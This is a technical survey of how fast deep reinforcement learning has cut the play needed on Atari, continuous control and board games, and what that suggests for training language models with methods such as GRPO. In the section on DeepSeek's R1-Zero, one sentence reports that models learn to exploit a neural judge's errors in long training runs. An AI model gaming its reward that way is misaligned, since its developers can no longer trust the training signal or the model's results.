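# Sample-efficiency progress in deep reinforcement learning and what it suggests for language-model training

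## Reinforcement learning in games and in language models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well they turned out. It isn't given the right action in advance. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses or evaluates the actions. From 2013 on, researchers developed deep reinforcement learning mostly on video games, simulated robots and board games, and over the following decade they greatly reduced the amount of play that an agent (the learning program) needs to reach a given level. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences. Developers now also use it to improve language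 models' mathematical reasoning and programming. It is an open question whether the progress in games is any guide to how fast reinforcement learning on language models will become more efficient, and the answer depends partly on whether one measures efficiency in steps of play, computation or hours.

### The loop in an Atari game

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), to play seven Atari 2600 games (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). The agent receives the screen image and chooses one of the joystick actions the game allows, using a rule called the policy. An emulator carries out the action and returns the next image, along with a reward equal to the change in the game score. Each such step is a sample, and a rollout is a complete attempt, here one full game. An update adjusts the network's weights based on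 the rewards so far, and play continues under the slightly changed policy.

Reward often arrives late. In Breakout the paddle has to be in the right place well before the ball knocks out a brick and the score moves. Agents therefore learn from the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually just below 1. A value function V gives the expected return from a situation, provided that the agent goes on with its current policy. The action value Q gives the same expectation for a particular choice of next action. The difference between them is the advantage:

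A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

for situation s and action a. If the policy collects 10 points on average from some position, and 12 when it begins by moving left, the advantage of moving left there is +2.

DQN learns a function Q, which predicts the discounted future reward from taking an action in a given situation. Each update moves that prediction towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest prediction for the next situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

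For these updates, Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames and drew random batches from them. Much of each batch therefore came from earlier versions of the policy, and learning from such data is called off-policy. An on-policy method updates only on data that the current policy has just produced, and then discards them. Storing the frames lets a single step of experience be used in many updates, which matters a good deal when experience is scarce.

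### The same loop with a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Yang and colleagues' mapping to reinforcement learning, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The environment only appends the token to the text, with no randomness, and the reward is usually zero until the answer ends.

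A verifiable reward is computed by an automatic check, without needing a person or a second neural network to judge the answer. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a box, and a short program returns 1 if that answer is 5050 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the check is a set of tests.

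The Chinese company DeepSeek used this loop to train its model R1-Zero, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge answers on these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge's errors in long training runs.

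When a language model is rewarded for its whole answer, the natural sample is one answer, so a sample is the same as a rollout. Counting tokens instead would give a number hundreds or thousands of times higher. It is therefore risky to compare sample counts from Atari directly with those from language models, but one can compare how fast each count falls over time.

R1-Zero's training was also partly off-policy. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the model had already changed 15 times by the time it trained on the last batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap policy lag. The usual correction is the importance ratio, which is the probability that the current policy gives a token or answer divided by its probability under the policy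 that generated it.

### GRPO's advantage, worked for four answers

R1-Zero's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate value network to supply the baseline for the advantage. For a language model that network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to estimate the worth of half-finished answers although the reward comes only at the end. GRPO drops it. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. For answer i with reward r_i, the advantage is

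A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The correct answer lies 0.75 above it and each wrong answer 0.25 below. The squared deviations add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is then 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (*DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it means. If one divides by three, as statisticians do for a sample, the figures are +1.5 and −0.5.)

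Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the whole text of a correct answer, including any unnecessary steps, and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so one correct answer in sixteen would get +3.87. When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, although, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, it has used its full generation budget. GRPO therefore learns only from problems that the model sometimes but not always solves. It also needs many answers per question, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

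### Three game domains and their units

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator with dozens of games. The Atari console shows 60 frames a second, but agents usually choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so one agent step is four frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended counting the skipped frames too, because how often an agent acts is itself a design choice. The long-standing protocol allows 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, according to *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024).

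*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) set a much smaller budget of 100,000 steps on 26 games (400,000 frames, or about two hours of play). This benchmark, now known as Atari 100k, allows one five-hundredth as much play as the older one. Each step is four frames, so confusing the two units gives a fourfold error. Papers do not always keep them distinct. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), for example, describes what seems to be the same budget of 10 million as transitions (steps) in one place and as frames in another.

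Raw scores do not compare across games, since a human tester gets about 30 points in Freeway and almost 70,000 in Private Eye. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give as

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Breakout reference values of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that scores 16.1 has covered 14.4 of the 28.8 points between them, so its human-normalized score is 50%.

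Researchers commonly report the median over all games, because a huge score in one game can raise the mean. The human tester scored far below the best players: *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the human world records have a median of about 4,400% on the same scale. Medians from only a few training runs are also unreliable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), the median for an agent named SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, while its average lead over a rival was only 0.08.

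In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated body by setting continuous quantities, whereas an Atari agent picks from a short list of buttons. Most of these tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One widely used set is part of OpenAI Gym, and *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced another. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all of the suite's tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and have episodes of 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000.

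An agent can learn the same task from states, which give the positions and velocities of the body as numbers, or from pixels, which are camera images from which it has to work out the positions. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), when the task is to catch a ball in a cup, the state is 8 numbers and the image is 3 × 84 × 84, or 21,168 numbers. Progress in learning from pixels can therefore come from better vision as well as better control.

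Board games end in a win, draw or loss, so there is no score to normalise. Players are instead compared by Elo rating, which is calculated from their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. On the standard scale, the chance that player a beats player b is 1 / (1 + 10^((b's rating − a's rating)/400)), so a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind used Elo to rate AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each program had one second per move. A program that searches ahead plays better with more time, so its rating reflects both its training and the search it does during the game.

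### Sample efficiency, compute efficiency and throughput

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a task. It compares sample counts at a fixed score because halving the number of samples is easy to interpret, while it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good. Compute efficiency is defined the same way, but with the total computation used for generating data and for updates instead of the number of samples. Throughput is the number of samples per second, regardless of what the agent learns from them.

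These can diverge widely. Suppose two algorithms reach the same score on a machine that performs 1,000 units of computation a second. A step of the game takes one unit and an update takes two.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 1 million | 4 million |
| Updates per step | 8 | 1 |
| Computation per step | 17 units | 3 units |
| Total computation | 17 million units | 12 million units |
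| Throughput | 59 steps a second | 333 steps a second |
| Training time | 4.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

A is four times as sample-efficient as B, but B needs about 30% less computation. If A ran on ten machines with no loss from splitting the work, it would have higher throughput than B and finish in under half an hour, while using the same number of samples and the same amount of computation. A would need less computation than B if each step took more computation. At ten units a step, A needs 26 million units in total and B needs 48 million; the totals are equal at about 2.7 units a step. In language-model training, the model's own computation produces every sample, so steps take a lot of computation, but so do updates.

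Real systems vary in the same way. Kaiser and colleagues used only about 100,000 real steps but trained their agent on 15.2 million more inside a learned simulation of the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists extra updates per step, as in Algorithm A, among the techniques behind BBF, then the best agent on Atari 100k. Dorner compares the throughput of DQN, which processed 200 million frames in 9.5 days, with that of DeepMind's 2019 MuZero, which processed 20 billion in 12 hours. MuZero was 1,900 times as fast but used far more hardware. Work on language models often leaves the overall efficiency gain unclear. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 reported both more efficient generation and needing less of it.

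### Forecasting from a reference class

Algorithms matter more if growth in training compute slows. A training run's results depend roughly on the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithm uses it. If computation doubles every six months and efficiency every twelve, the product doubles every four months. If computation stops growing, the product still doubles every twelve months through better algorithms alone. Amodei and Hernandez, cited by Dorner, estimate that the computation used in the largest AI projects doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and no budget can sustain that growth for long. The two factors are not fully independent, though, because researchers need computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

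One way to estimate the future pace of algorithmic progress is reference-class forecasting. To predict how long a railway tunnel will take, for example, a planner would look up how long comparable tunnels took, start from the spread of those results, and then adjust for what is different about the new one. This makes over-optimistic estimates less likely than adding up the expected duration of each stage, and it works best when there are many similar past cases.

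The past cases available for comparison with language-model training are Atari, continuous control and board games. They are few, and they overlap because the same laboratories worked on several of them, often with the same techniques. They are also not a random sample, because Dorner chose his tasks partly for their popularity and moderate difficulty, which left room for visible progress. His doubling times for sample efficiency already vary widely, from about 4 to 24 months. A different set of cases would give a different rate. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months, though this rate is for computation rather than samples.

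Results from these benchmarks need adjusting before they are applied to language models. Most of the agents started with random weights, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large share of the public internet when it receives its first reward. Most of the agents also drew their samples from a simulator that took little compute to run, whereas a language model has to generate each sample itself.

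## How fast the number of samples needed fell on Atari and continuous control

Dorner made what he believed to be the first systematic study of sample-efficiency progress in deep reinforcement learning, using results published up to August 2020. He estimated that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari, every 5 to 24 months in continuous control from states, and every 4 to 9 months in continuous control from pixels. Later papers extend the record to 2026, but most report the score after a fixed amount of play, whereas Dorner measured the amount of play needed to reach a fixed score. Judging whether the pace held therefore takes some care.

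### Samples needed for a fixed score

Dorner used published training curves, which plot score against samples, and trained no agents himself. He searched for papers with results on standard tasks, followed their references until he found no new ones, and noted where each curve first reached a chosen score. On Atari, he used the median human-normalised score over 57 games, and his targets were the medians of DQN and three later agents. Double DQN reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate action values, dueling DQN estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action, and C51 predicts a probability distribution over returns rather than only their average. For continuous control, he used scores on individual tasks: five walking and running tasks from OpenAI Gym, learned from states, and four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, learned from pixels.

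He then plotted the smallest number of samples any agent had needed by the date of each paper. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so a straight line through the points means exponential progress, and its slope gives the doubling time. A paper that set no record still adds a point at the level of the existing record, so a long stretch without improvement flattens the line.

| Domain | Target score | Doubling time |
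|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | Double DQN's | 10 months |
| | DQN's | 11 months |
| | Dueling DQN's | 15 months |
| | C51's | 18 months |
| Control from states | Humanoid, 6,000 points (fastest) | 4.8 months |
| | Hopper, 1,000 points (slowest) | 24 months |
| | Average of 10 targets | 11 months |
| Control from pixels | Cheetah Run, 400 points (fastest) | 3.7 months |
| | Cheetah Run, 800 points (slowest) | 9.2 months |
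| | Average of 12 targets | 5 months |

These ranges are wide. Over five years, a doubling time of 10 months means 64 times fewer samples, and one of 18 months means 10 times fewer. For control from states, the reduction over the same period ranges from a factor of 6 to nearly 6,000.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The rate of improvement depends a good deal on the target score. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, sample efficiency doubled every 24 months at a target of 1,000 points and every 8 months at 3,000. All five Gym tasks improved faster at the higher of their two scores, but Cheetah Run improved faster at the lower one, and progress on Atari was slowest at the level of C51, the strongest of the four baselines. Agents don't seem to improve consistently faster at either easy or demanding levels.

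The fitting method usually matters less, but it makes a large difference for C51's score. Besides his main method, Dorner tried fitting only the dates on which the record changed, and fitting the record continuously up to a chosen end date. For DQN's score, the main method gives 10.8 months, the record-dates-only fit 8.2, and the continuous fit 12.2. For C51's score, none of the methods gives a reliable estimate, because the record changed only once in three years. The main method gives 17.8 months. The record-dates-only fit gives 1.2 because it ignores the time when the record didn't change, and the continuous fit gives 25.6 if it stops in November 2019 and 42.6 if it runs to August 2020.

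The pixel results cover the shortest period, because the Control Suite dates only from 2018, and Dorner considered them his least robust. Progress may have been fast partly because many of these papers aimed to reduce the number of samples needed, whereas most Atari researchers of the time aimed for a high final score.

Progress on Atari was also uneven. C51 needed only slightly fewer samples than dueling double DQN, although it was published more than a year and a half later, and Dorner found almost no improvement during 2016. He suggests that researchers had used up the easy gains of 2015 and needed a new idea. Distributional methods, which began with C51 in 2017, provided that idea, and several improvements followed quickly.

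Progress on the full set of 57 games then stalled again, with the best sample efficiency Dorner found dating from 2018 and no improvement found in 2020. Researchers had turned partly to beating the human tester on every one of the 57 games and partly to learning from very few frames. Dorner may also have missed a record, because he could not obtain the training curves for DeepMind's MuZero and left it out of the fit. MuZero reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019.

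### The record on Atari 100k and in control

Most of the later work on sample efficiency on Atari uses the 100,000-step benchmark. The table below draws mainly on *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which lists scores for most of the leading agents. The table's last column gives the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all scores, which some recent papers report instead of the median.

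| Agent | Year | Steps per game | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, for reference | 2015 | 50 million | 220% | 96% | – |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 100,000 | 44% | 14% | – |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 2019 | 100,000 | – | about 15% | – |
| SPR | 2020 | 100,000 | 70% | 42% | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 100,000 | 195% | 109% | – |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 100,000 | 112% | 49% | – |
| BBF | 2023 | 100,000 | 225% | 92% | 84% (reduced setting) |
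| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 100,000 | 243% | 129% | – |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | 100,000 | – | – | 96% (reduced setting) |

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the agent SimPLe along with the benchmark. Data-efficient Rainbow is an older agent, Rainbow, with its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) adjusted for short runs. Its median here is inferred from the results of a later agent, DrQ, which scored 27%. DrQ's developers reported that this was 82% higher than data-efficient Rainbow's score. The DQN figures come from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021). That paper introduced EfficientZero and reports slightly different scores for it from those given here, a mean of 190% and a median of 116%.

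*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) tested MeanQ-BBF, which trains five BBF-sized networks together and averages their predictions. Its result is harder to compare with the earlier ones because every agent made only 2 updates per step, to save computation, and BBF does best with 8. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF under those conditions, but that doesn't show it would beat BBF with 8 updates. It won on only 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times the computation.

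For continuous control, Wang and colleagues compare agents on 20 Control Suite tasks, 10 easy and 10 hard, with a maximum score of 1,000. Agents get half as many steps on the easy tasks as on the hard ones.

| Agent | Year | Input | Steps (easy / hard) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2018 | States | 50,000 / 100,000 | 552 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | States | 50,000 / 100,000 | 517 |
| TD-MPC2 | 2023 | States | 50,000 / 100,000 | 741 |
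| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | States | 50,000 / 100,000 | 723 |
| CURL | 2020 | Pixels | 100,000 / 200,000 | 437 |
| DrQ-v2 | 2021 | Pixels | 100,000 / 200,000 | 410 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Pixels | 100,000 / 200,000 | 499 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Pixels | 100,000 / 200,000 | 726 |

For EfficientZero V2, the advantage of learning from states (exact positions and velocities) rather than pixels had shrunk to about a factor of two in the number of steps needed to reach the same score.

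By 2026, leading agents scored far above most of the targets Dorner had used in Gym. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *NASDAQ* that an agent called MR.Q scored about 13,800 on HalfCheetah, where Dorner had measured the samples needed to reach 2,000 and 6,000. On Hopper, though, MR.Q averaged about 2,700, below his higher target of 3,000. Liu and colleagues tested their own agent on 87 tasks, including Atari 100k and control from both states and pixels. They describe its scores as competitive with or better than those of the leading agents, and give equal weight to its shorter training time.

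### A doubling time from two points

DQN and EfficientZero reached similar medians with very different amounts of play, so they allow a simple estimate:

doubling time = months between the results / log₂(samples before / samples after)

DQN used 200 million frames and EfficientZero used 400,000, which is 500 times fewer, or about 8.97 halvings. DQN's results appeared in February 2015 and EfficientZero's at a conference in December 2021, 82 months later. Sample efficiency therefore doubled every 9.1 months on average, a little faster than Dorner's figure of 11 months for DQN's score.

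This calculation is reliable only if the two results are comparable. EfficientZero's median score was higher than DQN's (116% against 96% in Ye and colleagues' figures), so it probably passed DQN's level before it reached 100,000 steps. But DQN may have come close to its final level well before 200 million frames. EfficientZero's mean score was still lower than DQN's, at 190% against 220%. EfficientZero was also tested on the 26 games of the small benchmark, which according to Feigenbaum and colleagues do not require advanced exploration or memory, while Dorner's estimates cover 57 games.

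The larger doubt is about DQN's settings, because its developers weren't trying to save samples. Dorner reports that adjusting Rainbow's hyperparameters for small budgets, mainly by making more updates per step, improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold, at up to 32 times the computation per sample. If similar adjustments had made DQN ten times as efficient in 2015, the ratio would be 50 instead of 500, giving 5.6 halvings and a doubling time of 14.5 months. Whether to make this correction depends on what one wants to forecast. Learning that an agent can safely make many more updates per step is real progress, but researchers can mostly make that gain only once.

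### Whether the pace held after 2021

On Atari, the pace of improvement held until 2021 and has probably slowed since. With the budget fixed at 100,000 steps, the best median score rose more than sevenfold between SimPLe in 2019 and EfficientZero in 2021. By 2024, EfficientZero V2 had raised it by less than a fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the slowdown, because a score can't be converted into a number of samples without the training curves, and the median is harder to raise once the typical game is above human level. Measuring how few steps the newest agents need to match EfficientZero's 2021 score would settle the question, but the standard benchmark doesn't include that measurement.

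The evidence is clearer for control from pixels. CURL, released in April 2020, scored 538 on the Walker Walk task after 100,000 steps. If the number of steps needed had kept halving every 5 months, Dorner's average pace, the best agent of March 2024 would have needed only about 150 steps for the same score, which is less than a single attempt at the task. EfficientZero V2 scored 889 after 100,000 steps, which is a large improvement, but the earlier pace can't have continued for four years. For control from states, the 2023 agent TD-MPC2 still had a slightly higher average score than EfficientZero V2.

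Dorner had warned that progress would slow if it came more from tuning than from new insight, because good settings often don't carry over to new problems. BBF falls between the two. *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*, a blog post by one of its developers, describes it as a combination of recent techniques that the team arrived at through experiment rather than theory.

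### Weak baselines and rankings that reverse

If early researchers did not try to save samples and later ones did, some of the measured progress reflects only a change of aim. Dorner accepts this, but replies that a large effect would put the early agents well above his fitted lines, needing more samples than the trend implies, and that most of them are not there. This reply is not very strong, because the early agents are among the points that determine the line. If researchers' attention to sample efficiency grew steadily, the effect would make the line steeper without leaving those agents far above it.

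Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers working with 100,000 steps were wrong to assume that agents rank the same way there as at 200 million frames. They had usually compared their agents with Rainbow or its relatives, because those were the best at 200 million frames. Korkmaz trained seven older agents on Atari 100k. Dueling DQN, from 2016, had a median of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 8% and 5% for its successors QR-DQN and IQN, although all three are stronger than dueling DQN after 200 million frames.

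She also proves that such reversals are possible in a simplified setting, where the agent's value estimates are weighted sums of d features. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses, over K episodes, compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking episodes of one step, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is about

d√K + √d × I × K

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning many weights, and the second is the cost of a model that is too crude. Suppose a small model has d = 100 and I = 0.01, and a large one has d = 400 and I = 0.001. After 250,000 episodes the small model's regret is 50,000 + 25,000 = 75,000, and the large model's is 200,000 + 5,000 = 205,000. After 100 million episodes the figures are 11 million and 6 million, so the large model is now ahead. The theorem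 doesn't cover neural networks, but it does show that a richer model can be worse with little data and better with plenty.

This affects some published gains. DrQ beats data-efficient Rainbow by 82%, but it beats dueling DQN, the agent it was built on, by only 11%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports new runs of DrQ with different numbers of random seeds, in which DrQ's median was lower than Korkmaz's figure for plain dueling DQN.

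Some of Korkmaz's evidence is open to question. Dueling DQN leads clearly on the median, but its mean of 29% is behind double DQN's 32% and C51's 31%. She also gave all the older agents the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which were chosen for an agent based on dueling DQN and may have favoured dueling DQN in her comparison. Her criticism applies best to the early part of the record. Dueling DQN's median of 23% is higher than those of SimPLe and data-efficient Rainbow, so progress up to 2020 started from a higher level than the usual tables suggest. But it is little more than half of SPR's median and about a fifth of EfficientZero's.

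Other researchers have found similar differences between small and large budgets. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) reports that removing weights during training brought no gain on Atari 100k but clearly helped the same two agents when they trained for 40 million frames. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's lead over its rivals narrows as data increases. A doubling time therefore applies to a particular range of budgets. Dorner's Atari estimates describe agents that play for millions of frames, and they may not apply at 400,000.

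Poor baselines also appear in continuous control. Liu and colleagues gave OFENet, an older method, all of MR.Q's design choices except those about how the agent represents what it observes. OFENet then beat MR.Q on two of six tasks, roughly matched it on two others, and did much worse on the two hardest.

The choice of tasks also biases measurements of progress. Dorner concedes that the popular benchmarks he used probably became popular partly because agents kept improving on them. Korkmaz objects that Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games of Atari 100k from those on which SimPLe or Rainbow did well. Progress on randomly chosen games would probably have looked slower.

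### Noisy curves, few seeds and the choice of average

Training curves fluctuate, so an agent can reach a target score by luck before it can do so reliably, and one lucky run can hold the record for years. Dorner responds that the record changes regularly in most of his plots, so no single result dominates them, though C51's score is an exception. He also found that the training curves in papers rarely reach the final scores those papers report. DQN had the second-largest gap, which lowers the starting point and may exaggerate the measured progress since then.

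Differences in evaluation rules add to the noise. Dorner often couldn't tell exactly how a paper had evaluated its agents, and many papers on Gym tasks didn't specify which version they used. Some Atari experiments use "sticky actions", where the emulator randomly repeats the previous button press. Others, such as those in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), don't.

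Few papers include enough training runs to establish small differences between agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compared agents using 100 runs each and concluded that a reliable median on Atari 100k takes 50 to 100 runs. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, used 15. Feigenbaum and colleagues used 5, and Wang and colleagues used 3 for their control results. The increase from SPR's 42% to EfficientZero's 109% is far too large to come from random variation between runs, but a gap of a few percentage points may well come from it.

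Even the ranking of the best agents depends on whether their scores are compared by mean or median. BBF beats EfficientZero on the mean but loses to it on the median. EfficientZero V2 leads on both and scores higher than BBF in 16 of the 26 games, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* still named BBF as the best agent in late 2024. A few games can dominate the mean, and Breakout and Demon Attack supply more than a third of EfficientZero V2's. The median can miss a large improvement in a single game. It would not change if EfficientZero V2's score in Private Eye rose from 100 points to several thousand, which is still far below the human tester's level.

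The IQM drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so a few extreme results can't dominate it, but it still uses half of the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting the IQM with a confidence interval, because Atari scores are too skewed for an ordinary mean and standard error.

Published averages can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 243% and a median of 129% for EfficientZero V2, but applying the human-normalised formula to the individual game scores in their table gives about 268% and 123%. The same calculation reproduces their mean and median for BBF exactly.

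## Replay and repeated updates: learning more from each game step

The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes per new game step. DQN made one update for every four steps in 2015, while BBF, one of the strongest agents on Atari 100k, made eight for every step in 2023. This 32-fold increase is part of the reason agents now need so much less play, but it can't be the whole reason. Extra updates on the same data soon make an agent worse unless its developers change other things too, and Rainbow achieved one of the largest reductions in play without changing the replay ratio.

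### How DQN learns from a stored step

DQN's update rule is called Q-learning. When action a in situation s brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the prediction Q(s, a) moves towards this target:

target = r + γ × (highest value of Q⁻(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The update reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Q is the network that chooses the agent's actions, and Q⁻ is an older copy of it. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the highest prediction for the next situation is 10, the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If the network predicted 8, its prediction was 2.9 too low, and the update raises it slightly.

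Most of that target is the network's own prediction about the future, an approach called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the game to end, but an error in one prediction can spread to others.

The older copy, called the target network, limits this problem. Successive screen images look similar, so an update that raises the prediction for one situation tends to raise it for the next. If the target came from the network being trained, it would rise with the prediction, and the values could grow without limit. DQN keeps the copy fixed for a while and then replaces it with the current weights.

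Each update uses 32 random steps from DQN's store of past play, the replay buffer. Random draws mix situations from many games, whereas 32 consecutive steps would show nearly the same image 32 times. DQN updates after every fourth step, so it uses each step about eight times on average. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), both the buffer and the target network improve DQN's performance dramatically.

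### Rainbow's six additions

By 2017, researchers had published many separate improvements to DQN. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent.

Double Q-learning reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. If three actions are each worth 10 and the network predicts 9, 10 and 12, DQN uses 12 in its target because it always takes the highest prediction. Double Q-learning uses the current network to choose the action and the target network to value it. The two networks' errors partly differ, so the chosen action's value is less likely to be too high.

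Prioritised replay draws a step from the buffer with a probability that grows with the agent's last error on it, whereas DQN draws all steps equally often, including those it already predicts well. Rainbow makes this probability proportional to the square root of the error, so a step with four times the error is drawn twice as often. One weakness is that random events keep producing large errors even when there is nothing left to learn from them.

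Dueling networks estimate a situation's value separately from the advantage of each action, so what the agent learns about a situation from one action carries over to the others.

Multi-step learning spreads information about rewards faster. With DQN's targets, a reward that arrives on the tenth action from now affects the current prediction only after ten updates in the right order. Rainbow adds up the rewards from three steps before it uses a prediction, so four updates are enough. But those rewards depend partly on actions chosen by an older policy, and a sum of several rewards varies more than a single one.

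Distributional learning, which Rainbow takes from C51, assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns between −10 and +10. This distinguishes a certain return of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, even though both average 5.

DQN explores by occasionally taking random actions, which rarely produce the long sequences that some games require before the first reward. Noisy networks instead add random noise to the network's weights and learn how strong that noise should be, so the agent can keep experimenting in some situations after it has settled on an action in others.

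### Which additions mattered

Rainbow's median score over 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. It reached DQN's best level after 7 million frames, about 29 times fewer than DQN's 200 million, and overtook every other agent in the comparison within 44 million. Rainbow makes updates at the same rate as DQN, and full training runs differed in duration by less than 20% between the variants Hessel and colleagues discuss, so needing fewer frames also meant needing less computation. Rainbow took less than 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to match DQN, while a full run took about 10 days.

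Hessel and colleagues then removed one addition at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning hurt most, and the full agent beat both of these versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning hurt the next most, though it made no visible difference during the first 40 million frames. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score but raised the score in some games. Removing dueling networks or double Q-learning made little difference to the median.

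These results show what each addition contributes when the other five are present, not its value alone. Double Q-learning probably mattered little because Rainbow can't predict returns above 10 and actual returns were often higher, so its predictions were too low rather than too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the additions as repairs for different failures, and a repair adds little if another part of the agent already prevents the failure.

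Rainbow passed DQN's level at 7 million frames, long before distributional learning began to help, so most of the 29-fold gain in sample efficiency must have come from the other additions. This fits poorly with Dorner's suggestion that distributional methods restarted progress in 2017, though they may have done so by raising final scores or by drawing researchers back to the problem.

### More updates with the same method

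In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe, which trains mostly inside a learned simulation, needed far less play than Rainbow. The result surprised van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), who argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a replay buffer is already a perfect model of every step the agent has taken. A learned model that starts from the same situations can at best reproduce those steps, and its errors may mislead the agent. SimPLe probably did better because it trained far more on each real step.

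They tested this by adjusting Rainbow for a training run of 100,000 steps. Their version updated after every step instead of every fourth, used 20-step returns instead of 3-step ones, started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and had a smaller network. It matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

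The more frequent updates contributed most. When van Hasselt and colleagues went back to one update every four steps, the score fell further than when they shortened the returns. The agent also did much worse when they kept the old update rate but made each batch four times as large, so that it replayed the same total number of steps. It seems to benefit from updating its predictions more often, and larger batches don't make up for fewer updates.

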